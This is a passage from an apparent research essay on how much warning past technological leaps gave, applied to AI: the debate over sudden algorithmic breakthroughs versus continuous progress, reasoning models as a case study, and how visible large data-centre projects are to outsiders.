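| Almost none, or an adaptation of existing equipment | X-rays, Paris Gun | none to weeks |
| One very large project, or a new industry | fission bomb, penicillin, *Great Eastern*, Atlantic telegraph, George Washington Bridge, Soviet bomb, R-7 | 4 to 8 years |
| Other technologies that had to mature first | aeroplane, superconducting cable, public-key cryptography, Shor's algorithm | 6 to over 32 years |

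Each row contains jumps from two different sources, and the ranges of warning barely overlap between rows. Among cases with similar remaining work, the source makes little visible difference.

The American and Soviet atomic bombs come closest to a controlled comparison. The American project grew out of a discovery, while the Soviet one was an investment in something that already worked elsewhere. Both countries had to build an industry to produce the explosive material. The Americans took a little under four years from Roosevelt's decision to the Trinity test, and the Soviet Union took four years from Stalin's order to its own first test, though the similarity is partly luck. With superconductors, the source was the same but the warning differed. After a single discovery, physicists had five months' public notice of the next temperature record, and the power industry had two decades' notice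 of a working cable.

The grouping relies on hindsight, which is a serious weakness. In the summer of 1939, when most physicists doubted that a bomb was practical, a careful observer might have put it in the bottom row. Fleming's readers in 1929 could not have known that mass production would be the main obstacle to using penicillin. The amount of work remaining is a useful predictor only once somebody can estimate it, and for the bomb that estimate took more than a year after the discovery of fission.

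### Secrecy and visible thresholds

Secrecy explains less of the difference than we might expect. Outsiders had anywhere from no warning to about five years' warning of the four most secret projects, but doctors had only weeks to prepare for X-rays, which Röntgen announced publicly. The Paris Gun and the Soviet bomb were both military secrets, yet the gun surprised its victims completely, while American officials knew about the bomb project for four years. Krupp only had to modify existing guns, whereas Soviet factories needed tons of unusually pure calcium, and people noticed the shipments. A government can hide a small project much more easily than a new industry, and secrecy about the large projects hid their timing better than their existence.

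A threshold known in advance helps people predict the size of a jump, as with the speed of the first intercontinental missile. Predicting the date also requires steady progress towards the threshold. For superconductors, the obvious threshold was 77 kelvin, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen. The record in 1986 was 35 kelvin, and at the earlier rate of progress it would have reached 77 in about 2088, but researchers passed 77 within a year.

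### Reclassifying fission and moving the clock

Fission is the case a critic could most easily reclassify. If we count the bomb as a concentrated investment, the median warning falls to about four years for discoveries and rises to about five for investments. This is the order we would expect from common sense, but the difference is one year between groups of three and seven cases, and historians disagree by more than a year about when some of these warnings began.

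The choice of starting date matters more. If we ignore who could see what and just count the years from the source event to the first use that mattered, the median is about eleven years for discoveries and six for investments. If we count from the commitment to build instead, the median for discoveries drops to about four years, and penicillin's count alone falls by eleven. The median for investments stays at six, because an investment's source event is the commitment. So discoveries take longer than investments only if we include the time when a discovery existed but nobody was seriously trying to use it.

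When to start counting warning time depends on what those preparing can observe. A government that reads scientific journals can start at the discovery, but one that watches only budgets and building sites will usually have to wait for the commitment.

### How common large jumps are

The historical sample is small and far from random. Grace reports that 32 percent of the trends in AI Impacts' investigation contained at least one large, robust jump, but she considers this at best an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. On average, each trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of such a jump per year, or about 5 percent over fifty years at a constant rate. The jumps made up only 1.4 percent of the new data points but about 14 percent of total progress.

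The ten large, robust jumps are also not all independent, since four come from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic. At most one of the ten, the George Washington Bridge, came from a new idea, so the comparison's three ideas all come from outside AI Impacts' list.

Jumps were especially common in product features that are good to have but not the main point, such as the size of a ship. Including small and uncertain jumps, the 16 measures of this kind averaged 4.6 each, and the 22 others, such as the number of books produced per century, averaged 0.7. Jumps may come more easily where few people are trying to improve a measure, but Grace lists this only as a question for later work. If it is true, the *Great Eastern* is a poor guide to fields where many rivals are already spending heavily on the same goal.

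The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to reduce this selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been looking for jumps. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called the jump big in 12 technologies, or 24 percent of the 50. He guessed that about a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would be 4 technologies, or 8 percent.

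A comparison with AI Impacts' findings supports a discount of roughly that size. AI Impacts had already investigated eight of Sempere's technologies. He had rated seven of them as plausible big jumps, but AI Impacts found jumps in only three. His sample is broader but his judgements are quicker, so the two surveys have different weaknesses. Together they suggest that large jumps are unusual but not extremely rare.

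Neither survey settles whether the source of a jump predicts how much warning precedes it. AI Impacts planned to collect some of the necessary data. Its spreadsheet has columns for whether effort had suddenly increased and for how many years ahead major governments had anticipated each jump. But AI Impacts appears to have left the column on governments empty, and it wrote a note about causes for only one event, a warship.

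They did score most events from 0 to 5 for how fundamentally new the approach was. Nuclear weapons and the first Atlantic telegraph got 5, while the Paris Gun and the George Washington Bridge got 1. Such classifications can depend heavily on the comparison. The telegraph cable was a completely new way to send a message across the Atlantic compared with a steamship, but it was mainly a longer version of the cables already under the English Channel. Grace leaves open whether jumps come more often from insights than from "turning known cranks of progress".

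### Expected and unexpected inventions

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided inventions and discoveries into those people had imagined for centuries and those that, as far as he knew, nobody had foreseen much in advance. Arsov (2025), in *Quotes*, reproduces the two lists from a later edition, with sixteen entries in each. The unexpected include X-rays, nuclear energy, lasers and superconductors. The expected include cars, flying machines, submarines and spaceships, but also teleportation and telepathy.

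Clarke's lists record whether people had imagined something, not whether they could tell when it was coming, so they are weak evidence that the source of a jump affects how much warning precedes it. Most of the unexpected entries do depend on newly discovered phenomena, whereas a clever engineer from an earlier century could have understood an expected one such as the car. But people had dreamed of flying for thousands of years without having any reason to expect an aeroplane in 1903, and more than half of the expected entries have never arrived.

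The lists are also informal. In The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, Kevin Kelly finds no sign that Clarke searched old books for early predictions. He thinks Clarke instead asked whether a great inventor of the past would be baffled by the finished device. Kelly suggests that the surprising inventions mostly rely on invisible forces, such as radio waves. By that test, nuclear energy counts as unexpected, although physicists had discussed it for decades.

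Clarke's explanation of why forecasters go wrong is more useful than his lists. In what he calls a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts, but the vital fact is still undiscovered, so no warning is available. This happened to Rutherford with atomic energy. In a failure of nerve, the facts are all available but the forecaster refuses to accept where they lead, and so fails to recognise the warning.

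Clarke's main example of a failure of nerve is the long-range missile. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket carrying an atomic bomb was "impossible for many years" and that the public should leave it out of their thinking. Clarke points out that anyone who knew the bomb weighed five tons could calculate that the rocket would have to weigh about 200 tons, compared with 14 for the German V-2. The United States largely set the idea aside until it had lighter bombs, while the Soviet Union built the enormous rocket, the R-7. It flew less than twelve years after Bush spoke, so his forecast of "many years" was not absurd, though his advice to stop thinking about the subject was much worse.

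Clarke also describes an idea that took longer to realize than any in the table. In a chapter reprinted online as *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), he writes that Charles Babbage had worked out the principles of automatic computing by 1819, but that engineers could not yet make parts precise enough for his machine. Practical computers came only with the electronics of the 1940s. According to the reprint's editor, when the British government asked the Astronomer Royal in 1842 what Babbage's programmable design was worth, he answered "Worthless". He was wrong about the principle, but nobody in 1842 could have used Babbage's drawings to predict when computers would arrive.

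### Signs that precede major advances

If the source is a poor guide, other signs might work better. Korzekwa found that smaller, less famous advances often come shortly before a major one. For example, steamships cut Atlantic crossing times by a factor of four during the century or so in which the telegraph and the aeroplane first crossed it. But he admits that progress on many measures was speeding up between about 1700 and 1950, when most of his examples took place. If smaller advances come before almost everything, they cannot help us predict which jump is next.

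A jump itself may be a better sign that more is coming. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. Korzekwa gives similar examples, including telecommunications capacity, measured by how much data could travel how far, which doubled every six years before fibre optics and every two years afterwards. People who miss the first warning may therefore have even less time before the next advance.

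Expert agreement is not a reliable sign either. Korzekwa found that specialists usually disagreed about what would work until somebody succeeded. Manhattan Project scientists gave widely varying estimates of the first atomic bomb's power, and some expected it to fail completely. But they agreed on the outline of the problem, so he distinguishes their uncertainty from a lack of understanding. A field where specialists can say exactly what they don't know may be closer to success than one where they can't, but he has not tested this.

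Critics have two main objections to Korzekwa's patterns. The first, which Korzekwa accepts, is that he drew most of his cases from candidates for AI Impacts' list of jumps, so technologies that improved smoothly, such as mobile phones, hardly appear. The second is that a historian who can choose the measure, the starting date and what counts as the "first version" can fit a pattern to almost anything. For example, the steam engine's first version could be an ancient toy or an eighteenth-century mine pump. The second objection also applies to warning times, because someone has to choose the four dates for every case.

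### The argument that there is no fire alarm

Even good evidence may not persuade people to prepare. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no sign will convince everyone that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) is close.

Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students answered a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, compared with only 10 percent for those sitting with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it. Yudkowsky concludes that people hesitate because they fear looking foolish, not because they doubt the evidence. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of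 fire than smoke under a door, but people leave when it sounds because they know that everyone else has heard it too.

He expects no such alarm for AGI because specialists will always be able to dispute what a sign means. When a computer became world chess champion, many people concluded that chess was easier than they had thought, not that general intelligence was near. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* adds that people once proposed Go and the Turing test (whether a machine can pass for human in conversation) as signs that AGI was near, but that AI has since passed both without widespread alarm.

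Yudkowsky also argues that the date of an advance depends on what the best-informed people know, so everyone else will tend to think it is further away than it is. Even the best-informed can be badly wrong. Wilbur Wright recalled saying in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and Enrico Fermi thought in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was a remote possibility.

Yudkowsky doubts that confident forecasts rest on any real model of progress. At one conference he asked a panel of leading AI researchers for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers. He also cites a survey of 352 AI researchers in which the wording of the question changed the forecast. Those asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance of this within 44 years, while those asked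 about every *occupation* gave the same chance within 121 years.

Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, accepts much of the conclusion but thinks the historical evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Wright told the story in 1908, when it made his achievement sound more impressive, and in 1901 he may have been expressing frustration rather than making a forecast. Fermi put his "remote possibility" at 10 percent, and events with that probability should happen one time in ten. The secrecy around the bomb was due to the war and may not apply to other technologies.

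Aird's strongest point is that someone who searches all of history for mistaken experts will find a few whether experts are wrong 1 percent of the time or 99 percent, so those examples are very weak evidence of how often experts are wrong. The same selection problem affects any list of ignored warnings, since historians seldom write about warnings of things that never happened.

One reader replied that Fermi's 10 percent doesn't vindicate his forecast. If experts say "remote" when they mean one in ten, people who rely on their words are no better off than if the experts had been wrong. That seems right for recognised warning, which depends on what listeners understand. But Aird is right that this is little evidence of how well the experts themselves could judge the odds.

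Grace (2021) questions whether people need an alarm at all. Most risks have nothing like one, and people respond gradually as evidence accumulates and a few speak up early. A reader of her essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, answered that alarms are rare because they are costly to set up, so their absence is a problem somebody could fix. A real fire alarm works because a building's owner installed it before there was any smoke.

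The history of the atomic bomb supports both sides. As Yudkowsky's argument predicts, no sign in 1939 convinced physicists in general that a bomb was practical. Yet governments responded without waiting for everyone to agree that the danger was close. Britain and Germany tried to secure uranium within days of the neutron count's publication, while most experts still had doubts. In 1947, Eisenhower had the air force start watching for foreign nuclear tests, even though analysts did not expect a Soviet one before 1950.

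## Could a new algorithm bring an AI jump that nobody saw coming?

A new algorithm could bring an AI jump with almost no warning if it needed little further work and ran on computers that people already owned. X-rays met similar conditions in 1895, when they needed little further work and could be produced with existing equipment. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks a future algorithm will meet them too. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and a team at Google DeepMind expect weaker versions to appear first. The history of language models partly supports both views. Researchers found the most important algorithm of the past decade with a single machine, but most people noticed only after five years and far more computing.

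### A small group with a few chips

Today's leading AI systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn mostly by predicting text and need data centres to train. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, the ability to reason much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects somebody to find a different kind of AI that will reach it.

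Byrnes thinks the missing algorithm is fairly simple, and he cites the human brain as evidence. The cortex, its outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units with a similar structure, and the instructions for building the whole brain have to fit in our genome. That one design was enough for people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex learns, so he concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm has yet to be discovered.

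Byrnes also expects it to need about a thousand times less training compute than developers were using for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough, though he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips, which are easy to get and almost impossible to track. Tens of thousands of groups could then train a superintelligence.

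Byrnes's most unusual premise is that little research would remain after the discovery. He estimates that going from an AI that looks irrelevant to a superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years. By his account, the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress. LLMs become useful quickly because they imitate what people have written, but Byrnes thinks this makes it hard for them to go much further. A brain-like AI would have to learn nearly everything for itself, so most of the work would go into making it useful at all. He compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but making it far better than any human then takes little research.

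From these premises, Byrnes estimates that the change from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take two years at most and could happen within a week, during a single training run. He does not assume that the AI improves itself, although that could shorten the period further. Until shortly before superintelligence, the work would look like any other obscure research field, and the developers might never release an intermediate version.

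He is in effect claiming that hardly any work would remain after the discovery. If he is right, jumps like X-rays are a better guide to how much warning to expect than the atomic bomb or the aeroplane.

The brain is good evidence that a powerful learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence about how people will find it. The genome could encode thousands of separate tricks that researchers might have to work out one at a time. Byrnes replies that neuroscientists have already written about 100,000 papers on the brain's details, so researchers could quickly fill the gaps once they understood the main idea. He says he believes LLMs will fall short, but he doesn't argue for this premise in the essay. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* complained that only intuition supports the claim that a small group, watched by few people, will succeed suddenly.

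To explain why nobody has found the algorithm yet, Byrnes pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. He argued that such a problem may still have a simple answer, since many proofs are hard to discover but look elegant in hindsight. He also predicted that LLMs would remain research tools like code editors, but AI systems have since produced major proofs themselves. If they can also search for new learning algorithms, the algorithm he has in mind may come from a large AI company after all.

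### Worse versions first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) makes the best-known argument for expecting more warning. It is usually easier to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will probably make the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still be very powerful, and people would notice its effects. Something completely new and transformative should therefore rarely arrive without meaningful precursors, as Scott Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

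The profit motive also supports this argument. Christiano reasons that if a company can raise a given sum to build an AI that could take over the world, somebody could almost certainly have profited six months earlier by spending half as much on an AI that merely transformed it. He therefore predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output currently doubles about every 25 years, so a four-year doubling would be easy to notice.

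But a worse version can provide little warning. The ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin was a worse version of the one that did so at 93, and readers of the first paper had only five months before the better one arrived. A precursor may also be useless. A pile of uranium slightly too small for a chain reaction contains nearly all the right parts but produces almost no power. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for years that an AI with 95 percent of the necessary ideas may likewise have far less than 95 percent of the effect. Christiano's argument is strongest where many companies are trying to sell each intermediate step, as they are with LLMs but not with the obscure research that worries Byrnes.

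Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, applied the argument to Byrnes's scenario. The first version of a brain-like algorithm would probably be inefficient, so it would work first on a large cluster of chips. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with far more computing power would have an AI that could automate large parts of AI research. Developers could also combine the early version with LLMs, which would make it useful sooner and draw attention to it.

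He also questions the comparison with AlphaZero. Go programs took many years to improve from the level of ordinary players to that of the best. Even AlphaZero, he estimates, needed 30 to 300 times more computing to go from skilled human to strongly superhuman play. A group that had to buy that much more hardware would need time and would leave traces, but one that could rent an existing data centre might need only weeks.

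Byrnes answers that progress would be slow only if a specific bottleneck let the new AI do impressive things but kept it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He cannot think of one. Greenblatt suggests that the bottleneck could be inefficiency. The first version might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and researchers would have to close that gap step by step. Nobody can settle whether there would be such a bottleneck without knowing the algorithm.

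### Google DeepMind's argument for continuity

Google DeepMind has built its safety planning around a similar expectation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", which means that general AI ability will grow fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase. The assumption doesn't cover calendar time, so ability could still rise very quickly if a company suddenly used a hundred times more computing power.

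They can tolerate a sudden improvement if it is not too large, does not happen too often and affects only a narrow ability. For example, an AI that suddenly became excellent at writing malicious software might still be too weak at planning to carry out a complicated attack.

Part of their evidence is Grace's historical finding that large jumps are rare. They explain why this should hold especially in fields where thousands of people work on the same goal. Researchers in such a field divide the problem into parts. If every part is necessary, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the parts can replace one another, total progress is the sum of many contributions, so one success changes it less.

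On two broad benchmarks, researchers could predict the score of a language model trained with ten times more compute to within 20 percentage points. Another team used models trained with a twentieth of the compute to predict the average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point. Shah and colleagues searched for individual tasks on which a model had gone from guessing to over 90 percent correct in a single step, and found only a few. In the two they describe, training compute had also grown about tenfold or more.

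Some apparent jumps come from how people score answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and counts as correct only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time solves 11 percent of such problems. At 90 percent per step it solves 35 percent, and at 99 percent it solves 90 percent. The same progress looks steady to someone tracking single steps but like a leap to someone tracking finished problems. Shah and colleagues admit this is limited comfort, because people usually care about finished problems and may not know in advance which steps to track.

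They consider thresholds the most plausible reason that progress might not be continuous. Asking a model to write out its reasoning, for instance, helps only once the model is large enough. They still expect thresholds to have little effect on overall ability, because other technologies also have thresholds and yet rarely make large jumps.

The assumption covers only the current approach to AI. Shah and colleagues say they would have to fundamentally reconsider their plans after a sufficiently large change of approach, such as the one Byrnes predicts. They consider such a change unlikely because companies have already put their money, hardware and staff into the current methods, and no rival method looks nearly as promising. These are good reasons to expect few people to work on alternatives, which hardly counts against Byrnes because he expects a handful of people to make the discovery.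 Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that rising costs could push more researchers towards cheaper methods.

They mention one more exception, which needs no new kind of AI. Someone outside the AI companies could find a technique that makes existing models much more capable and works through ordinary public access. Everyone already using those models could adopt it at once, much as laboratories with a Crookes tube could make X-ray pictures.

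### Do important algorithms look good in small tests?

Whether a small group could find a decisive algorithm depends partly on how well the algorithm performs in experiments that use little compute. Researchers compare algorithms by compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method needs 3 × 10^20 FLOP to match a model trained with the new method using 10^20 FLOP, the gain is 3.

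An improvement is scale-dependent if its gain grows with the amount of training compute. Take a made-up algorithm whose gain is 1 at 10^20 FLOP and grows as compute to the power 0.2. At 10^26 FLOP, compute is a million times larger, and a million to the power 0.2 is about 16. The costs below use a rough 2025 estimate from the comments on Byrnes's essay, about $200,000 for 3 × 10^23 FLOP:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain | Approximate cost of the run |
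|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 0.4 | under $1 |
| 10^20 | 1 | $70 |
| 10^22 | 2.5 | $7,000 |
| 10^24 | 6.3 | $700,000 |
| 10^26 | 16 | $70 million |

A student who tested this algorithm at 10^18 FLOP would find it worse than the old method and probably drop it. A more careful student would run several small tests and find that the gain rises by about 58 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. For less than ten dollars, she could then predict the break-even point and perhaps the large gain at 10^26 FLOP. Both predictions would depend on the pattern continuing.

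Something similar happened in 2022, when DeepMind researchers found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Developers had followed the earlier recipe for two years. The new balance between model size and text is known as Chinchilla, after the model that demonstrated it. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, it makes no difference at about 10^20 FLOP but gives a gain of roughly tenfold or more at the largest scales. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the mistake lasted because it mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it took many expensive runs.

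Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain. They removed important innovations from a small model one at a time and could account for less than a factor of 10. Other innovations from the literature added less than another factor of 10.

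Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. The team compared the Transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The Transformer's gain was 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Forethought reports that the team's estimates add up to a total gain of about 21,400 from 2017 to 2025, given how training compute actually grew. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been only 155, nearly all of it from the switch to the Transformer.

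The extrapolation behind these totals is fragile. The team's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for the LSTM, but the conclusions extend to 10^23. Epoch's two figures imply that the Transformer's gain grows as compute to the power 0.42. Forethought gives the second figure as 28 at about 10^17 FLOP, which implies a power of 0.32. At 10^23 FLOP, the gain would be about 13,600 with a power of 0.42 and about 2,500 with 0.32. The estimates also leave out improvements in training data, which Epoch thinks may explain much of the progress.

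A team at the University of Chicago's XLab reached a similar conclusion by a different route (Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). The team tested several innovations on a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Three that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5. The team estimated from the literature that the Transformer gives a gain of 10 to 50 or more at large scale, and that innovations which need a lot of compute account for perhaps 99 percent of all gains so far. Because the team tested only one model size, its experiments could not show how any gain changes with scale.

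Josephson lists the Transformer among the innovations that often do little at small scale. Gundlach's measurements contradict this. They show a large gain, 6.3, at 10^15 FLOP, an amount of arithmetic that a modern gaming card can do in a couple of minutes. The gain grows with compute, but anyone who trained a tiny Transformer could have seen that it was better. In 2017, its inventors at Google trained their largest version in three and a half days on one machine with eight chips.

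In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined how much computing power researchers needed to develop 36 algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if a law had limited each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight modern data-centre chips. Barnett concluded that caps on computing alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

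Barnett counted innovations without weighting them by their gain, so his result is compatible with XLab's estimate that a few large ones produced most of the total gain. The Transformer fits both findings, because a small team could develop it, but its users needed enormous amounts of compute to get most of the benefit.

Outsiders can easily miss the discovery of such an algorithm, but its large-scale use is hard to miss. The paper that introduced the Transformer appeared in June 2017 and was mainly about translation. ChatGPT brought the design to the general public over five years later, in November 2022, after companies had spent heavily on ever larger training runs. Anyone who followed those runs from 2020 had good reason to expect something like ChatGPT, though a reader in 2017 had none.

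A similar discovery today would probably come with less notice, because the data centres now exist. In 2017, much of the remaining work was to find out whether very large models were worth the money and then pay for them. A company that found an equally good replacement for the Transformer could try it on its existing chips within months. If the new algorithm were scale-dependent and researchers had overlooked it while training runs were small, its whole gain would arrive at once. Forethought makes the related point that an algorithm that gives a gain of 3 today might give a gain of 100 if someone found it later, when training runs were larger.

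Even a 16-fold gain would not meet AI Impacts' standard for a jump, which is ten years of progress at once. Estimates of software progress vary widely, but if efficiency improves threefold a year, a 16-fold gain is about two and a half years of progress, and ten years would take a gain of about 59,000-fold. The gain needed would be about 1,000-fold if efficiency doubles each year, and ten-billion-fold if it improves tenfold, which is Epoch's best guess. To count as a jump, a new algorithm must therefore either be far better than anything since the Transformer or allow something that the old method cannot do with any amount of compute, and Byrnes expects both.

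He also uses Gundlach's results to support his case. He argues that if improvements to the core algorithm since the Transformer add up to only a factor of about 10, then people get close to the best possible version of an idea soon after they have it, and a brain-like AI would likewise need little refinement. He admits that this is weak evidence. It rests on one design, and it leaves out the years of work on data and reasoning that turned early Transformers into useful assistants.

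### Reasoning models as a test

The most important recent advance in AI methods was the reasoning model, an LLM that works through a problem at length before it answers. Developers give a model problems with answers that a computer can check, let it make many attempts, and train it to favour the reasoning that led to correct answers. OpenAI released the first widely known example, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The company reported that the full o1 model solved 74 percent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad when given one attempt at each, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o, its leading non-reasoning model.

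Several signs came first:

| Date | Sign | Who could see it | Time before o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Google researchers show that models do better when they write out their steps | readers of AI papers | over 2½ years |
| March 2022 | Researchers train a model on its own successful reasoning | readers of AI papers | almost 2½ years |
| May 2023 | OpenAI researchers train a model to check each step of a solution | readers of AI papers | 15 months |
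| July 2023 | OpenAI hires Noam Brown, an expert on AI planning in games | anyone who followed him online | 14 months |
| November 2023 | Reuters reports on Q*, an internal OpenAI project that could solve school-level mathematics | newspaper readers | under 10 months |

OpenAI's researchers therefore seem to have had an early prototype at least nine months before the release. Readers of AI papers had known the basic idea for more than two years, but it had many rivals, and nothing published by then showed how well it would work. The report on Q* gave little detail and came as OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, and many researchers thought it was exaggerated. Late 2023 was the earliest that an informed observer had good reason to rank reasoning above the alternatives, and most users learned of it when they could try it.

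The long wait after 2022 is easier to understand if this kind of training works only once a model succeeds often enough to learn from its successes. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 1 percent chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts, while a model that solves it one time in ten will almost certainly have some. Larger models succeed more often, so the same idea could fail on a small model and work on a later, bigger one. Forethought thinks the method probably depends strongly on scale, but notes that nobody has measured this cleanly. A small group could have had the idea in 2022 without being able to show how well it worked.

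Copying took much less time. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning and did not publish its training method, but DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a preview of its own reasoning model in November 2024, and Google followed in December. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview, DeepSeek published R1 with its weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) and a description of its training method. Anthropic added extended reasoning to Claude in February. None of these companies had to build a new kind of computer. A government that learned about reasoning models from the first release had about four months before R1's published method let any well-equipped laboratory make one.

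The effect on general ability was large but looks more like an acceleration than a jump. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score of 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch has found that the best ECI score has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024. At that rate, it gains roughly one extra year on the earlier trend every year, so it would take about a decade to get ten years ahead. The change was much more sudden on competition mathematics.

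Reasoning models could still have caused the acceleration, even though Epoch dates it to April 2024, five months before the first public one. Epoch's date is where the two straight lines that best fit the data meet. Suppose, for illustration, that growth rose from 8 to 15 points a year in September 2024, and that the first reasoning models also added 3 points at once. The two lines would then meet about five months earlier, in April. Better non-reasoning models released that spring and summer may also have contributed.

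In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested which best predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. The analysis came out in April 2026, 19 months after the release of o1-preview. Trend analysis can confirm that the pace has changed, but anyone who waited for this analysis would have had no warning of the change.

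### Signs outsiders can still see

Hiring was one of the better early signs of reasoning models. When Brown joined OpenAI, he wrote publicly that he would try to make the reasoning methods used in games general, and that success might one day bring language models a thousand times better than GPT-4. Outsiders could learn from this what OpenAI considered worth pursuing, but not whether it was working. Companies have to recruit specialists from a fairly small group, and they often announce where they are going.

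Published papers are a weaker guide to AI progress than they used to be. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. Flyorov could learn something from the missing nuclear articles in 1942 because the journals were otherwise normal. The leading AI companies now withhold most of what they know, so a lack of papers on any particular method reveals very little. A sudden gap would be more informative in a field where people still publish freely, such as the study of learning in the brain.

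None of these signs would help much in the case that worries Byrnes. He expects the important early work to appear in public, as papers and code about small experimental models. The researchers might have no reason to hide it and might not realize how close they were to a jump. Until their AI could do something LLMs could not, an informed reader would have no good reason to single out their project from dozens of others.

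## How much notice does a very large computing project give?

A very large computing project is hard to hide. Outsiders can usually watch the site for one to four years before it reaches full power, and estimate its size quite well. They learn much less about the AI the project will produce, because a company can get a far stronger model from the same chips by using them differently or finding better methods.

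### From an empty factory to Grok 3

In June 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would build a supercomputer in a disused appliance factory. xAI began training on part of the machine, called Colossus, in late July. By early September it had 100,000 Nvidia chips running, and on 17 February 2025 it released Grok 3, which it had trained on Colossus. The public had a little over eight months' notice before the model's release.

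| Stage | When | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting out the factory and installing 100,000 chips | May to September 2024 | 122 days, according to xAI |
| Adding another 100,000 chips | after September 2024 | 92 days, according to xAI |
| Main training of Grok 3 | finished in early January 2025 | at most 5½ months |
| Further training and testing | January to February 2025 | about 6 weeks |
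| Permit for gas turbines | January to July 2025 | about 6 months |

Developers normally secure permits and power before a large computing project starts running. But the Memphis grid could not supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers and did not apply for a permit for 15 of them until January 2025. The county granted the permit in July, more than four months after Grok 3 came out, so its approval gave no advance warning of the model.

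Colossus was quick partly because the building already existed. In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that planned data centres of a gigawatt or more (about the output of a large nuclear reactor) would take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach their first gigawatt. With another half a year for training and testing, someone who noticed construction begin would have roughly one and a half to four years' warning before the release of a model that needed the whole site.

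A government could go further. Epoch estimated in 2025 that if the United States pooled its chips and spent as large a share of its economy as it did on the Apollo programme at its peak, it could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That run would be some 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's and would take the equivalent of 27 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) and 7.4 gigawatts of power. But training compute has been growing so fast that even this run would be only about two years ahead of the trend, well short of a ten-year jump.

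### What outsiders can see

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so its cooling equipment is a good guide to its power. Epoch's researchers count the fans and chillers in satellite pictures and work out how much heat they can remove. In January 2026 Musk said that xAI's second Memphis site had reached a gigawatt, but Epoch found enough cooling for only about 350 megawatts.

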